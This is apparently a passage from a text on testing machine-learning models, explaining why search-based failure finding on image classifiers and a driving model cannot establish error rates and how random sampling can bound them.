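A *safety argument* is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. In such an argument, a single true failure is firm evidence that the model gets at least one recognisable image wrong, but it cannot show how often this will happen in use. A search that finds a failure near each of 100 seeds shows that such images exist, but a camera may produce one every hour or never. A corrected count has the same limit, because it gives the number of true failures in a batch that the search selected.

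A failure rate also needs a denominator that fits the claim. If the claim is about readable images, the tester should divide the true failures by the number of readable images that kept their label. Estimating that number requires checking a sample of the passing tests too. The tester should count failures to reject unreadable images separately, with their own denominator, because a combined rate would not measure either requirement.

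Finding no failures supports a much weaker conclusion. Riccio and Tonella propose that a system passes the quality check if its frontier lies entirely outside the valid inputs. Neither of the better models quite met this standard, although the car came close, failing on only one valid road. Even a model that met it would have passed only for the parts of the frontier that DeepJanus reached from particular seeds by editing only curves. A digit classifier could pass while failing on every digit with a grey background, because DeepJanus never produces such images.

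The result also depends on the validity check. DAIV kept about 13% of the valid digits from DeepXplore. If a check keeps each true failure with that probability, it has a 5% chance of discarding every one of 21 true failures. So even when the check accepts no failures, there could still be about twenty true ones.

Testers need a random sample, not a search, to put a numerical limit on the error rate. If people confirm the labels of 3,000 generated images drawn at random and the model gets all of them right, its error rate on images from that generator, with those settings, is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. If a search finds no failures, the tester can instead report the seeds, the kinds of change and the number of attempts, and can rerun the search on a model with a deliberately inserted fault to see whether it finds that fault.
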